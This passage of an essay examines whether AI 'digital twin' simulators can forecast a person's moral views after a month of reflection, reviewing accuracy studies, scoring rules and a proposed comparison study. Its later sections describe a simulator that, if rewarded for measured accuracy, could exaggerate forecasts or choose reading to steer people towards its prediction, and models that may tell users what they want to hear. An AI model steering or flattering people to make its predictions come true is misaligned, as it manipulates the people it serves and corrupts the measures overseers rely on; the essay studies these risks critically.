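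Ana may also have an advantage because her moral views are internal. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposes that people know their inner traits, such as how anxious they are, better than others do, but that others who know them well are better judges of outward behaviour, such as how funny they are. Dunning agrees that people have privileged insight into doubts and mixed feelings that they keep to themselves. The experiments on choosing homes and films also found that people know a good deal about what they currently value. Ana's private doubts could be the best available evidence of how the month will go. But she would still have to turn them into a forecast, and the students in MacDonald and Ross's studies did badly at that step.

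None of these studies gave people a moral question, had them forecast their later opinion, and then asked them again after they had studied and discussed it. Molouki and colleagues come closest, since they checked forecasts of values against later answers, but their participants went on with their lives in between. The organisers of a deliberative poll could test this more directly by adding one question at the start that asks participants how likely they are to hold each view at the end. A second group could see each participant's first answers and make the same forecast. The organisers could then compare both sets of forecasts with the participants' final answers.

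## How well simulators do, and how to score them against the person

That test would need a fair way to score the forecasts. Researchers have scored simulators many times, but nearly always on people's present answers. The figures they quote most often can greatly overstate how well a simulator predicts an individual's answers.

### Dividing by retest consistency

A perfect simulator would still miss some of Ana's answers, because people answer the same question differently on different days. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) allowed for this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, surveyed them, and repeated the surveys two weeks later. A simulator's normalised accuracy is its accuracy divided by people's retest consistency, which here is the share of answers they repeated. In the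 original version of the study, simulators built from the interviews had a normalised accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this means the simulators matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own, not 85% of the time.

Park and colleagues have since revised the study using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and now report raw accuracy on 150 questions. The last column below shows that accuracy divided by retest consistency.

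| Predictor | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model (Qwen3.5-27B) trained for the task, with both | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

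Predicting the most common answer for every participant gives a normalised accuracy of 75% without using any information about the individual. A more informative score is the share of the gap between that baseline and retest consistency that a simulator closes. Claude closes 5% of the gap when given demographic facts, 50% when given the interview, and 67% when given both the interview and survey answers.

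The smaller model did best because it had also learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. But the same training with only demographic facts about each person gave 62.2%. Population data helped much more when the model also had detailed information about the individual.

Retest consistency isn't a true maximum either. Suppose that Ben answers yes to a certain question 80% of the time, regardless of what he said before. Two of his answers will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of occasions. A predictor that always says yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or 1.18. It beats Ben's consistency because it always picks his likelier answer, whereas his second answer is as erratic as his first. In general, if *p* is the chance of a person's likelier answer to a yes-or-no question, the best possible normalised accuracy is

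*p* / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

This equals 1 for someone who always gives the same answer or answers at random, and it reaches about 1.21 when *p* is 0.71.

The difference can matter in practice. In the life-story experiment by Abdel Haq and colleagues, people who saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later chose the same life 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that people behaved as if they were choosing at random 30% of the time and following their true preference otherwise. On that estimate, a simulator that always predicted people's true preferences would match 85% of their choices (all of the 70% and half of the 30%), for a normalised accuracy of 1.14.

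So a simulator that scores above 100% hasn't necessarily learned more about people than they know about themselves, and one that scores 92% may be further from the best possible score than it seems. People may also look more consistent because they remember their first answers, or less consistent because they change their minds between surveys.

Retest consistency is some evidence of how well people can predict their own answers when they have no particular reason to change their views. If the participants had predicted that they would repeat their answers two weeks later, they would have been right 79.5% of the time, more often than any of the simulators. Ana's month of reading is different because it gives her reasons to change her answer.

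### What personal information adds

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested simulators on questions unlike those used to build them. They ran 19 new studies with participants from a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans, each of whom had already answered more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, simulators built from those answers had a normalised accuracy of 88%. The new studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's actual answer. For example, on a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.833.

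| What the predictor used | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The model with the full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is much less impressive than it sounds. The full record raised accuracy by 0.014 over the unpersonalised model, and its advantage over demographic facts was small enough to be chance. It did help the simulators rank people, but the correlation rose only to 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between them. People's forecasts of whether they would vote had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did, but that was an easier kind of question and the two correlations can't be compared directly.

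The original version of the interview study reported a much higher correlation. Peng and colleagues explain that it was calculated across questions within each person, whereas theirs is calculated across people for each question. The two can differ greatly. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to poison future people's water for a trivial benefit, but far fewer agree that future people count equally. A simulator that predicted the same high score for everyone on the first statement and the same middling score on the second would follow the pattern of most people's answers, so its correlation within each person would be high even though its predictions could not distinguish Ana from Ben.

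*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reports both kinds of correlation for the same public dataset. On 17 decision tasks, the correlations within people were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30 and were no better than chance for about half of the tasks. The researchers tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For personality questions, the most relevant subset of a person's answers worked nearly as well as the full record, so more information about Ana may help little unless it bears on the question.

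The simulators also tended to predict answers that were too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. A good predictor should do some of this when it is uncertain, as the weighted average showed, but it means the forecasts are worst for unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* therefore checks predictions separately for people with unusually low or high personality scores. Only a few combinations of model and trait, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4, showed convincing signs of individual prediction.

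Simulators may also have the fault of reasoning more coolly than people do, which could easily be mistaken for skill at predicting a considered view. In a standard scenario that tests whether people treat harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by doing nothing, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine. For the simulators whose refusal rates the psychometric study gives, the rate was between 0.2% and 9.4%. Ana will still be a person after her month of reading, so a forecast of what a more detached reasoner would conclude could be wrong about her.

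The results from Park and colleagues are more encouraging. With both the interview and the survey answers, Claude's predictions matched the person's answers on 73% of questions and matched the predictions it made knowing nothing about the person on 64%. With only demographic facts, the figures were 61% and 75%. The additional information brought the predictions closer to the individual.

The two studies used different models and measures, but the questions probably explain part of the disagreement. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which people also talk about in a long interview. The interviews contained an explicit answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten, even though the researchers had removed questions that overlapped too closely. When the same participants played economic games for real money, personal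 information didn't improve the predictions. Claude's average error with the interview and survey answers was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. So if Ana's transcript doesn't touch on the far future or anything closely related to it, another hour of conversation about her childhood may not improve the forecast much.

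In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), language models answered surveys as the chief financial officers of particular companies. As the models received more of each officer's earlier answers, the share of the variation in optimism that their predictions explained rose from about 10% to nearly 50%. For optimism about the officer's own company, adding the officer's previous answer to the model's prediction did not improve it. But that previous answer wasn't a forecast, and an officer who expected to be gloomier next quarter might have said so if asked.

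A model can also predict people fairly well without knowing anything about them individually. In the life-story experiment, GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice between two stories about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. Another randomly chosen person who saw the same two stories matched that choice 61% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues say this does not show that language models know our preferences better than we do. Another person predicts poorly because they choose erratically and have their own tastes, whereas the model chooses more consistently and mostly sides with the majority. The researchers estimate that always following the majority's true preference would be right about 71% of the time. Telling GPT-5.4 about a person's age, family and attitudes to work, money and risk made no meaningful difference.

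### Predicting a change of mind

All these tests used answers people gave without a period of reflection. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that such tests mainly show how well simulators predict withheld answers, not how much future questioning of real people they could replace. Ana's trustee needs to know whether the simulator can replace asking her, since he would use it instead of waiting for her to do the reading.

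*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a simulator can predict how an individual's view will change. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants gave their view, read three comments from an online debating forum, and gave their view again. Six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B) then predicted each person's second answer. The models had the same three comments, along with the person's first answer, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality traits.

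Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias, but this is a weak test because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest bias, 0.01 points on a five-point scale, but it missed individual answers by an average of 0.82 points, the second-largest error of the six. Gemini had the smallest average error, at 0.64 points.

The models overestimated how often people would change their minds, but underestimated how much those who did would change. They also couldn't tell which comments people would find convincing. For every model, the average correlation between its ranking of the three comments and the person's was within 0.04 of zero. This is a serious weakness for forecasting Ana's month, because the forecast depends on which arguments will persuade her.

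When Pohl and colleagues withheld people's first answers and had the models guess those too, all six models failed to predict the second answers. In tests with three of the models, removing demographic details and personality traits made no consistent difference. So Ana's current view about future people is probably more useful to the simulator than her age and temperament. Three forum comments are also very little reflection, and the study doesn't show whether the errors would grow or shrink over a month.

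Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used a much more substantial event. In 2019, America in One Room brought together 526 registered voters to discuss immigration, healthcare and other subjects, and surveyed them before and after. Wali and Tayyab simulated each participant from 13 demographic facts, including party. They gave these personas the same kind of balanced briefing and compared how the personas' and participants' answers changed on 72 questions. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the full set. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 of the questions for all 526 personas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 answered 20 for 100 personas each.

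No model matched the way people had revised their beliefs. The differences were clearest on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether they are thinking clearly. In the table, a positive number means greater hostility on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Participants | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real people | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
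| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on four of these five questions, but on only 12 of the 47 questions about policy. Wali and Tayyab think the models rely on stereotypes of how partisans behave instead of working through the briefing as the person being simulated would. A model could therefore describe a Republican's present opinions plausibly and still be wrong about how balanced information would change them.

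In another experiment, the researchers replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, and the GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas both became less hostile by 0.75 points. That is more than three times the change among real people after the whole event, and it can't have come from considering arguments about politics. The researchers did not measure how much the answers would have varied if they had just repeated the question, so it is hard to say how much of any shift was a response to the briefing.

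Jang and colleagues did include such checks in their work on simulated deliberation in South Korea. They tested GPT-6-sol, GPT-6-luna, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen-3.8-flash. In debates on seven policy questions, between 35% and 50% of the GPT-6-sol agents changed sides. But for five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when each agent saw only its own contributions as when it took part in a full debate. Asking the agents the same question again, without any discussion, changed 16% of answers.

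Their simulation of the nuclear panel had similar faults. Before reading anything, between 29% and 89% of agents, depending on the model, favoured resuming construction, compared with 57% of the real panel. Letting agents see each other's contributions, rather than only their own, changed the final share by at most 9 percentage points. The researchers also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument appeared to be their own earlier statement, and in every model they were less likely to switch when it came from another participant than when it had no named source. So these agents may change their minds, but not for the reasons people in a discussion group would.

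Neither deliberation study tested a simulator built from an interview, as Ana's is. The real participants also had moderated discussions and questioned experts, which the simulations only partly reproduced. The America in One Room test used older models than Claude Opus 5.5, which did well on the General Social Survey. A simulator with a richer record and a newer model might do better, but a good score on present answers is not enough to show that it would.

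### Predicting no change

Simply predicting that nobody would change their mind would have been more accurate than these simulations. For the Korean panel, this rule would have predicted a final share of 57.0%, 2.2 points too low, while the debating agents were between 10 and 29 points too low. On the five questions about the other party in America in One Room, the rule would have been wrong about the average change by 0.21 points. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the five models, was wrong by 0.23 points and had hardly changed its answers.

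These are group averages, in which opposite changes cancel out, so the rule could do much worse for individuals. Its average error for individuals is the average size of their changes. A simulator has shown some ability to foresee changes of mind only if its average error is smaller than that.

The same test applies to Ana, whose "no" amounts to predicting that she will still hold her present view at the end of the month. If she is right, she may have foreseen how she would respond to the arguments, or she may have just assumed that her view wouldn't change. We can't tell which from one correct forecast. Since people tend to predict too little change in themselves, we shouldn't give her much credit for it.

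### A direct comparison

No published study appears to have scored both people's own forecasts and a simulator's forecasts against the same people's views after reflection. But the studies described here have most of the necessary parts, and researchers could combine them. They would recruit people for a real period of reading and discussion and, before it began, record each person's starting views and collect several forecasts for that person.

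| Forecast | What it uses | What the comparison could show |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The person's answer before the month | Whether anyone can foresee changes of mind |
| Base rate | How earlier participants with the same first answer ended up | Whether a forecaster knows more than how such people usually respond |
| The person's own | Whatever the person knows | Whether self-prediction beats the simple rules |
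| Simulator | The interview, questionnaire and first answer | Whether it meets the minimum of matching the person |
| Simulator without personal data | The question and the reading list | Whether the personal data improved the forecast |
| Combination | The person's forecast, the simulator's and the base rate | Whether each forecast adds something the others lack |

The researchers would have to set the weights for the combination using an earlier group of participants, because choosing them after seeing the results would give the combination an unfair advantage. They should also give one version of the simulator the person's own forecast, because a simulator without it is at a disadvantage unrelated to its ability.

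Everyone should give a probability instead of a yes or no. A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. Suppose Ana gives 45% and the simulator gives 80%. If she ends the month accepting equal weight, she scores 0.55² = 0.30 and the simulator scores 0.2² = 0.04. If she ends by rejecting it, she scores 0.45² = 0.20 and the simulator scores 0.8² = 0.64. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. Park and colleagues scored their simulators' stated probabilities this way for 200 participants.

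The forecasts would have to stay sealed until the final survey, since hearing a prediction might influence the view it is about. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale with 88 online workers, who saw GPT-4o's predictions of their survey answers only after answering for themselves. The study also gives some evidence that a model's predictions are more accurate when it is more confident. On a seven-point scale, the average error was 0.97 when the model was more than 75% confident and about 1.48 on the remaining questions. A simulator could therefore decline to forecast when it is unsure, provided that the researchers report how often it declines and compare its forecasts with people's forecasts on the same questions.

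Ana knows she predicted "no," and she might be reluctant to prove herself wrong. The researchers could check for this by having a randomly chosen group skip the self-prediction and comparing their final views with everyone else's. Another group should answer the surveys without doing the reading, to distinguish the effects of reflection from ordinary inconsistency. *DeliberationBench* used a control group for a similar purpose when it measured how people's views changed after discussing political issues with a language model. Their answers to the America in One Room questions moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

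A second survey about two weeks after the month would show how stable the final views are. This matters because unreliable answers hide differences between forecasters. Suppose that 15% of people's final yes-or-no answers fail to reflect their settled view, and that this happens equally often whichever forecast was right. If *a* is the share of settled views that a forecaster predicts correctly, the share of recorded answers that it gets right is

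0.85*a* + 0.15(1 − *a*) = 0.15 + 0.7*a*

A simulator that was 10 points more accurate than the participants would appear only 7 points more accurate. Even a perfect forecaster would appear to be right 85% of the time.

The comparison would need fairly many people, because only cases where the two forecasts disagree can show which is more accurate. Suppose Ana's kind of forecast and the simulator's differ for 30% of participants, and the simulator is right in 60% of those cases. Its overall accuracy is then 6 percentage points higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 195 disagreements, which would take about 650 people. Asking each person several moral questions would help, but less than recruiting more people, since one person's answers tend to be correlated.

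Separate results for atypical people would require a larger study. If they made up 8% of participants, as in the earlier weighted-average example, a study of 650 would include about 52 of them and only about 16 disagreements. The researchers could recruit more of them, but they would have to decide who counts as atypical before the month begins. Choosing people whose final views were furthest from the average would favour self-prediction, and choosing people who forecast unusual views for themselves would favour the simulator. It would be fairer to use answers that people gave before making any forecast, and to count someone as atypical if unusually few of their answers match the most common ones.

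## Whether a stated prediction changes the view it predicts

If the interviewer tells Ana that the simulator gives her an 80% chance of accepting equal weight, she will start her month of reading with that figure in mind, which may make her more likely to accept equal weight. *Steering* means moving a person towards a predicted view by making, stating or acting on the prediction, whether or not anyone intends it. Steering can also make a simulator look more accurate than it is.

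### Accuracy without knowledge

Suppose a simulator makes a yes-or-no forecast for each of 100 people. If the developer keeps the forecasts sealed, 60 turn out to be right. If he tells people their forecasts at the start, 10 of the 40 people the simulator would have been wrong about change their views to match. Measured accuracy rises to 70%, but the simulator has no more information about anyone than before.

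This can reverse a comparison with self-prediction. Suppose 65 of the same people would forecast their own views correctly if they didn't see the simulator's forecasts.

| Whose forecast is right when the simulator's is sealed | People | Converted by hearing the simulator's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 0 |
| Only the person's | 20 | 5 |
| Only the simulator's | 15 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | 5 |

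With sealed forecasts, people predict their own views correctly in 65 cases and the simulator is right in 60. Once people have heard its forecasts, the simulator is right in 70 cases and people are still right in 65. Converting the five people in the second row makes their correct predictions wrong. The five in the last row had made the same wrong prediction as the simulator, so converting them makes both forecasts right.

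Some people may also react against a forecast. If hearing it led 10 of the 60 people the simulator was right about to reject the predicted view, accuracy would return to 60%, and nobody could tell from that figure that the forecasts had changed 20 people's views.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, point out that this creates two ways to predict well. In the terms used here, their argument is

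error after telling = error when sealed + (error after telling − error when sealed)

The first term on the right depends on what the simulator has learned about people, and the term in brackets is the effect of steering. In the example, 30% = 40% + (30% − 40%). A developer who always announces the forecasts sees only the 30%.

If he trained the simulator to minimize that figure, he could teach it to exaggerate. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, given here with invented figures, shows why. Suppose people like Ana have a 60% chance of ending at yes if they hear a forecast of 50%, and each extra 10 points in the forecast raises their real chance by 3 points.

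| Forecast people hear | Their resulting chance of yes | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The middle forecast is the accurate one, but the 75% forecast gets the best score. Although it is 7.5 points too high, stating it moves people towards a view that is easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it. Stating the probability one believes gives the best Brier score only if the statement doesn't affect the outcome.

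Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like the middle one performatively stable, because the outcomes it leads to give the developer no reason to change it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one such forecast exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. But there may be several. If people reach yes 80% of the time when told 80%, and 20% of the time when told 20%, both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A developer who always announced 80% would never find out that 20% would also have come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers for this reason, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable model end up with the one with the largest error.

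### Deferring to the predictor

Ana might take a forecast as evidence about the moral question and change her view. This can be reasonable. If she trusts that the month will improve her judgement and accepts the 80% forecast, she should already be more than 40% confident in equal weight, as the earlier calculation showed. But she might also defer to the simulator without any evidence that it predicts well.

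Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with 1,305 participants in four studies. In the main task, based on Newcomb's paradox, participants could take Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both, although the "AI" did not really predict anything. They chose without knowing the prediction, and they knew that their choice could not change what was in the box. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

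Between 41% and 45% of participants took only Box B, compared with 15% to 26% of those who were told that a random device had determined its contents. Naito and Shirado describe the more than 40% who took only Box B as treating the AI as a predictive authority. Since some people leave the dollar behind even with a random device, the AI accounts for 15 to 30 percentage points of the share who took only Box B.

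Participants had no information about how accurate the system was, but on average they guessed about 62%. Someone who treats their own choice as a sign of what the system predicted would expect $3 × 0.62 = $1.86 from taking Box B alone and $1 + $3 × 0.38 = $2.14 from taking both. Even on that reasoning, leaving the dollar makes sense only if the system is right more than two thirds of the time. People who took one box didn't rate the system as significantly more accurate than people who took both did.

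The effect also occurs when the predictor is human. In written scenarios, such as one about a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 37% of the time when a human expert had predicted them, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when nobody had. It is unclear how much of this applies to Ana, because participants never heard a forecast before choosing and had money at stake on the system's prediction, whereas nobody will pay Ana for matching the simulator.

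Research on moral advice is closer to Ana's situation, because telling her that she would accept equal weight after careful thought comes close to recommending it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had 663 people in the UK judge everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. An adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4o then recommended the selfish option, and participants judged the case again. A recommendation with no reasons moved them about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale. Good reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient, moved people about 7 points the other way.

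In an earlier study with 490 people, some participants first saw the adviser give useless answers, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Its later advice about the dilemmas persuaded people as much as advice from an adviser that had given sensible answers. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each piece of advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

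The result about reasons has another possible explanation. Most people can see for themselves that $300 is more than $200, so hearing it from the adviser may have added little. Ana hasn't yet read the arguments, so good reasons might make more difference to her. But the results suggest that a developer can't prevent deference just by attaching an explanation to the 80%.

### Adopting a description of oneself

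Ana might also hear the forecast as a description of the kind of person she is, and start to think of herself that way. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that extend research on choice blindness to moral and political views. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements on paper. A glued slip then came off the page, exposing statements with the opposite meaning next to the original ratings. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69% of people accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued fluently for it. Even when people had chosen the most extreme rating, they missed the reversal 31% of the time. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), a study of political attitudes during a Swedish election, participants noticed even fewer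 of the altered answers, at most 22%.

The changes can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 participants rated political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected only half of the moved answers. When they answered again a week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained the false answers than among those who had only read them out. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. If this applies to forecasts, an interviewer who tells Ana the 80% figure and asks her why she might come to accept equal weight could influence her more than one who only tells her the figure.

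Other studies suggest shallower effects. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, unlike in Sweden. People were also less confident in altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but it claims this effect only at the time of the study.

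In all these experiments, people believed they were looking at their own answers. Ana would know that the 80% came from a simulator, which makes it easier to reject. On the other hand, she couldn't check a forecast of next month's belief against her memory, as she could a false record of a past answer. Nobody in these studies received a forecast, so the studies can't show which difference matters more.

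### Choosing the arguments

A system that predicts Ana's view may also help choose what she reads. In the example of the hundred reading orders, she ended at yes in 90% of the orders that began with the arguments for equal weight and 30% of those that began with the objections. A system that predicted yes would therefore be three times as likely to be right if it put the favourable arguments first rather than the objections. This can happen without anyone lying to Ana or intending to persuade her. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same effect on video platforms, where a system predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

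AI systems can be very persuasive when told to argue for one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI shifted ratings by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses for persuading people, shifted them by 8.3. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real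 donations for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

This matters because, in the earlier test with forum comments, language models couldn't predict which comments a particular person would find convincing. A system that can quickly give Ana many arguments doesn't have to predict which one would persuade her. But the models in these experiments were instructed to persuade, and a simulator that only reports a probability is not. The danger is greatest when the same system forecasts Ana's view and talks to her about the question, especially if its developer rewards it for accurate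 forecasts.

### Acting before the person has reflected

People can also make a forecast come true by acting on it. Suppose the trustee believes the 80% forecast and redirects Ana's donation to a charity for future generations. The charity then sends her its newsletter and invites her to meet its staff, and she spends the month hearing from people who accept equal weight. The interviewer might have a similar effect by placing her in a sympathetic discussion group because he expects her to fit in.

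Naito and Shirado's fourth study shows how acting on a prediction can raise its accuracy. In it, 201 people played the box game for five rounds and saw the results after each. For some, the system always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Those who took only Box B got nothing, and fewer people in this group did so as the rounds went on. For the others, the system always predicted that they would take only Box B, and their behaviour hardly changed. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the system's prediction for each person stayed the same.

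Naito and Shirado say this pattern is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. But people could follow it without much faith in the AI, because the researchers left the box empty based on the prediction, which gave people a good reason to behave as predicted. Faith in the AI may better explain why 31% still took only Box B in the fifth round, after it had been empty four times, compared with 15% under the random device in the earlier study.

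Acting early can also keep anyone from finding out that the forecast was wrong. If the trustee moves the money and Ana never does the reading, she never reaches a reflective view to compare with the 80%. He might then take her silence as agreement.

### Whether resembling deliberation is enough

Not all influence is a problem. If Ana changes her mind about future generations because she learns something important from a language model, the conversation has served the purpose of her month of reflection. *DeliberationBench* proposes distinguishing this kind of influence from manipulation by checking whether people who talk to a model change their views in the way participants in deliberative polls do.

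In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Most people talked about policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers compared the average change of opinion on each of 65 proposals with the change in four earlier deliberative polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations about policy. The researchers found no such relationship among people who talked about travel.

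On the America in One Room questions, the standard deviation of people's views also fell by 0.13 points in the polls, on a scale from 0 to 10, but rose by 0.11 after the conversations. That increase was not clearly larger than in the group that discussed travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

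*DeliberationBench* treats a match with the polls as initial evidence that the influence is acceptable, but warns that models may change people's views by very different means. If people all deferred to a chatbot that only told them how the deliberative poll came out, their views would change in the same direction as the poll participants' views. The chatbot would score very well even though nobody had considered a single argument. Landes and colleagues found that a bare recommendation moved people about as much as one with good reasons, so the worry is more than theoretical. A model might also get a low score for telling people something true and important that the poll's briefing left out, if that moved them the other way.

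Researchers could test whether the model's arguments changed people's minds by giving some people only its conclusion and others the full conversation. If the conclusion alone changed people's views as much, the arguments probably contributed little. This comparison would be more informative than asking people why they changed their minds, because participants in the choice-blindness studies gave fluent reasons for answers they had never chosen.

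Even a strong result on this test would be only about averages. A model could mislead Ana about future generations while the average change across thousands of users matched the polls. So a lack of resemblance to deliberation is a useful warning, but the test can't show that any particular person's change of mind was legitimate.

### Whether later endorsement can settle it

*Constructive Alignment* looks at the individual. It turns reflective endorsement into a condition that a system has to meet:

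*D*(*τ*; *θ*) ≤ *ε*

Here *τ* is everything that happened, *θ* is the person's final preferences, *D* is their dissatisfaction with *τ* as judged by *θ*, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction the system may cause.

The obvious objection is that steering changes *θ*. Suppose a simulator steers Ana into accepting equal weight, and she is now glad to be rid of her old view, which she considers a moral mistake. If the simulator had steered her towards rejecting equal weight, she might be just as glad to have avoided a foolish idea. Her endorsement would be sincere in both cases, so the system would pass either way. Carlsmith's novel raises the same problem, because its readers become egoists and are pleased with the change.

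Her endorsement is weaker evidence that she reflected fairly if people often endorse views they were steered into. Suppose half the people who changed their minds did so through fair reflection and half through steering, and 90% of each group endorse the change. Half of those who endorse it were steered, so endorsement is no evidence of how they changed their minds. Now suppose the researchers first explain to everyone how the system chose their reading and show them the best arguments it left out. If endorsement stays at 90% in the first group but drops to 45% in the second, two thirds of the people who still endorse the change reached it fairly. Endorsement after full disclosure is therefore better evidence, but a third of the people who give it were still steered.

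In addition to endorsement, *Constructive Alignment* requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, and it limits how far the system may move those preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. Suppose Ana's expected view at four weekly checks would be 3, 3, 4 and 4 on the 0-to-10 scale without the simulator, and 4, 5, 6 and 6 with it. The differences add up to 7 points, which the designers would compare with the maximum they had set.

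This is an improvement because the comparison doesn't depend on whether Ana is happy with the result. But someone has to choose the maximum and the baseline. The paper allows for different baselines in different settings, such as a human tutor in education. A simulator that moves Ana a long way compared with reading alone might move her very little compared with a good teacher. The measure also compares expected views. If a system were as likely to push Ana 3 points up as 3 points down, her expected view would be the same as without it, and the measured influence would be zero. Designers would also need to compare the full range of possible outcomes.

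They could also ask Ana before the month which kinds of influence she accepts. She might welcome strong arguments and the simulator's forecast, but refuse to let it choose her reading secretly. The steering has not yet affected her answer, but her answer isn't decisive either, because people sometimes object to an influence they later have good reason to value, as a pupil might object to a difficult course. If Ana accepted the method beforehand and still endorses it after full disclosure, there is much less reason to suspect steering than if she only endorses the result.

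### Limiting the influence

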